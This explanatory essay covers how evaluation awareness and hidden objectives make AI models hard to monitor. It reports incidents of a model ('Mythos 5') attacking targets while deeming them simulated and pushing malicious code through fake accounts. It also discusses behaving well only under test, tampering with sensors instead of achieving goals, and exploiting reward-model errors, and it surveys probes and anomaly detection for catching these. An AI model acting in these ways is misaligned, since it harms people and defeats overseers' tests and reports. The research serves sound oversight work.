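Current models often notice that they may be in a test. In 96% of runs of one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that help overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

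Researchers can look for this awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its written reasoning. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from others. The best had an AUROC of 0.829, meaning that a randomly chosen test prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen other prompt about 83% of the time. Another probe scored 0.816, while a classifier based on prompt length scored only 0.584, so the model's activity carried more information about whether a prompt was a test than the prompt's length did.

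This awareness makes good behaviour weaker evidence of an agent's goal. Ordinarily, 59 clean runs are enough for 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves in less than 5% of conflict scenarios, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. In the worst case, the agent behaves well whenever it thinks it may be in a test. Only 4% of runs would then be informative, and testers would need about 1,475 runs to get 59 informative ones.

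Anthropic and AISI face this ambiguity with the models that came after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether those models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being in a test. The better behaviour fits both explanations.

In the AISI incident and in simulated replications of it, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the original incident, the model acted harmfully while believing the situation was simulated, so we can't assume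 that awareness always makes a model look better than it is.

The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model acts differently in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. An invariant model could consider every time whether it is being tested without any effect on the results. That thought may also be common in real use. If it occurred in 90% of real interactions, and the model's behaviour depended on the setting only through that thought, the rate of any behaviour could differ by at most 6 percentage points between tests and real use.

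Anthropic has a more relevant measure, which scores how far internal signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice by the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then assigns the score. Mythos 5.2 scored high on 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 on 36% and Opus 5 on 32%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A transcript could count towards the 43% whether the awareness made the model's choice safer or more reckless.

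### Classifiers that behave identically

If tests can't distinguish two goals, any further evidence has to come from inside the model. In 2024, Samuel Marks, one of SHIFT's developers, reduced this to the problem of *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers give the same answer on every input in some set, but one does the intended task and the other does a different one. An investigator has to work out which one does the intended task, without labels for any input on which the classifiers disagree.

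In the hard form of the problem, the investigator has no task inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but can use general text. In the relaxed form, the investigator also has such inputs, but not their labels. The two forms roughly correspond to levels (a) and (b) on the scale of available data, and SHIFT handled an easy case of the hard form. Marks's general recipe is to inspect each classifier's features, as in SHIFT, and prefer the classifier with fewer features that look wrong for the task.

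Marks expects this recipe to fail completely in one important case, where two classifiers are built on a hypothetical model that knows more than any human. One classifier judges whether a statement is true, and the other judges whether smart humans would think it true. They agree on every statement that people can check reliably. The first might have a feature for "true" and the second a feature for "true according to smart humans".

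Someone reading the passages that activate each feature would see little difference, since both features would be active on "Paris is the capital of France" and inactive on obvious falsehoods. The features would differ on statements that smart humans get wrong, but the people reading the passages would get those wrong too. Telling the features apart by inspection would therefore be as hard as telling the classifiers apart. Friedl and colleagues' honest agent and evaluation simulator pose the same difficulty.

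Marks hopes that studying how features interact could help. For example, a feature for what humans believe might draw on features that represent what humans can observe. Finding such a connection would provide evidence about how the model computes its answer, in addition to the list of passages that activate the feature.

He is more optimistic about *measurement tampering*, in which a system interferes with a measurement instead of achieving the outcome being measured. In his example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a camera shows whether the diamond is there. If rewarded for the camera image, the system could protect the diamond or fake the image. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is in the vault, and the other predicts whether the camera will show it.

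Marks argues that the camera classifier has to represent the camera on every input, while the diamond classifier often doesn't. An investigator could then check whether an answer depended on camera features, which people can recognize much more easily than a difference between two kinds of truth. The argument is plausible, but a good diamond classifier might also use the camera image, because the image is usually reliable. If it did, finding a camera feature wouldn't be enough. The investigator would have to see whether the classifier still relied on the image when someone had tampered with it, and only the relaxed form provides that kind of input.

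### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, asks a more general question. Suppose a model can predict a reassuring camera image through two mechanisms, either because the diamond is safe or because someone has faked the image. Can an efficient algorithm always tell which mechanism is responsible in a particular case? If so, investigators might detect tampering without first knowing which feature to look for.

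ARC's closest approach to a counterexample comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether $n$ is prime picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and passes $n$ if

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

meaning that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. All primes pass, and nearly all numbers that pass are prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. One is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor of 561, all happen to divide 560. A prime passes without any such coincidence.

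Someone who had only the Fermat test and searched for a number that passed it and had some property rare among primes might find a Carmichael number. Similarly, someone who searches for plans that lead to a reassuring camera image might find a plan that fakes the image.

For primes, stronger tests solve the problem. When $n$ is prime, a number whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$ must itself leave remainder 1 or $n-1$. The Miller–Rabin test checks for violations of this rule by repeatedly halving an exponent. For example, $2^{560}$ and $2^{280}$ both leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but $2^{140}$ leaves 67, so 561 is not prime. However, people had the Fermat test long before they found these stronger tests in the 1970s. ARC sees no obvious way to derive a stronger test automatically from the Fermat test, so a network might learn a useful predictor without learning how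 to distinguish the mechanisms behind its predictions.

ARC had no example of clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient algorithm could separate. It considered this weak evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be separated efficiently, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. It estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

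If no efficient algorithm can separate two mechanisms, better interpretation of features won't help, because a practical inspector couldn't compute anything that tells them apart. Training the model to answer honestly would fail for the same reason. ARC's alternatives include making sensors so hard to fool that doing the intended task is easier than fooling them. But ARC thinks a world would be unstable if only strong defences kept powerful systems from tampering with sensors.

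### Experiments in which investigators know what to look for

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can find a correct answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition questions with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. In another set, the model given Bob's name judges whether two sentences contradict each other by looking for negation words, as a classifier relying on the spurious feature in MultiNLI would.

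Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. For a probe, the training data are fully confounded, because in Alice's prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. On Bob's prompts, the two often differ. The measure of success is the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

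The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder experiment, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
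| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with answers | 75% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy ones, with answers | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy ones, without answers | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All, without answers | 15% |

A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers. The average floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means an AUROC of roughly 0.79. That is well above chance but leaves many errors, and the best method recovered only 40% of the gap on a set of science questions.

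Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the model's activity that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It needs labels only to determine which end of the direction means "true". It did much worse when its training data included Bob's prompts, possibly because "what Bob will say" satisfies the same condition as "what is true", since Bob won't affirm both a statement and its negation.

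The choice of layer also helped. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. They could choose this layer using only Alice's prompts, but this method helps only if the model represents the truth before it computes its output.

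These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. They don't address Marks's hardest case, because people knew the right answers to all the questions, and a probe for "true according to smart humans" could have done just as well. The probes also test for what the model knows, not for its goal. Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out, so finding such knowledge inside an agent wouldn't show that its goal was to avoid the harm.

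*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) covers the relaxed form of the case that Marks expects to be easier. Investigators get trusted examples, on which the measurements are known to be accurate, and untrusted inputs without the true outcome. One of the four datasets is about a diamond in a vault. Simple detection techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement, and the paper describes its datasets as easier than real tampering would be, and less realistic. Marks proposed using the benchmark to test interpretability methods, arguing that a method that can't detect reliance on a camera is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

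The investigators in the 2026 work on Claude also knew what to look for. Järviniemi and colleagues began with a recorded attack and tried to explain it. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it scored transcripts for evaluation awareness, which it had defined in advance.

### Experiments in which they do not

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* requires no description of the bad behaviour. It flags an answer when the model's internal activity is unlike its activity on trusted examples. Mallen and colleagues combined the probe scores from every layer into a list $x$, then measured how far it was from the scores on Alice's easy questions:

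$$\sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list for those questions, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the scores normally vary and how they vary together. The same deviation therefore counts for more in a layer where scores normally vary little than in one where they vary a lot. The detector had no examples of Bob's errors, but it separated his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

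This is the most encouraging result for unknown faults, though the experiment was favourable to the method. A single name switched each model between two ways of answering, so some of the unusual activity may have come from the name. A proxy goal that guided the agent throughout training might not produce unusual activity later, because the trusted examples would already reflect it. Mallen and colleagues also warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult when honest answers to hard questions look unusual too.

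In March 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether human auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models (the systems that score answers during training) rate highly, including exploiting their known errors. The model also exploited errors that training had not rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

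The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. That access therefore seems to have mattered, but the result doesn't show how much feature inspection contributed, because the training data contained direct clues to the objective. In a follow-up, the researchers compared eight auditing techniques when they already knew the objective, so the comparison doesn't test whether a technique that can confirm a suspicion would also have prompted it.

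Even the teams in the blind test knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had good reason to keep looking until they found something. Auditors of an ordinary model don't know whether it has a hidden objective. If they find none, the model may not have one, or it may have one that looks as harmless as "true according to smart humans".
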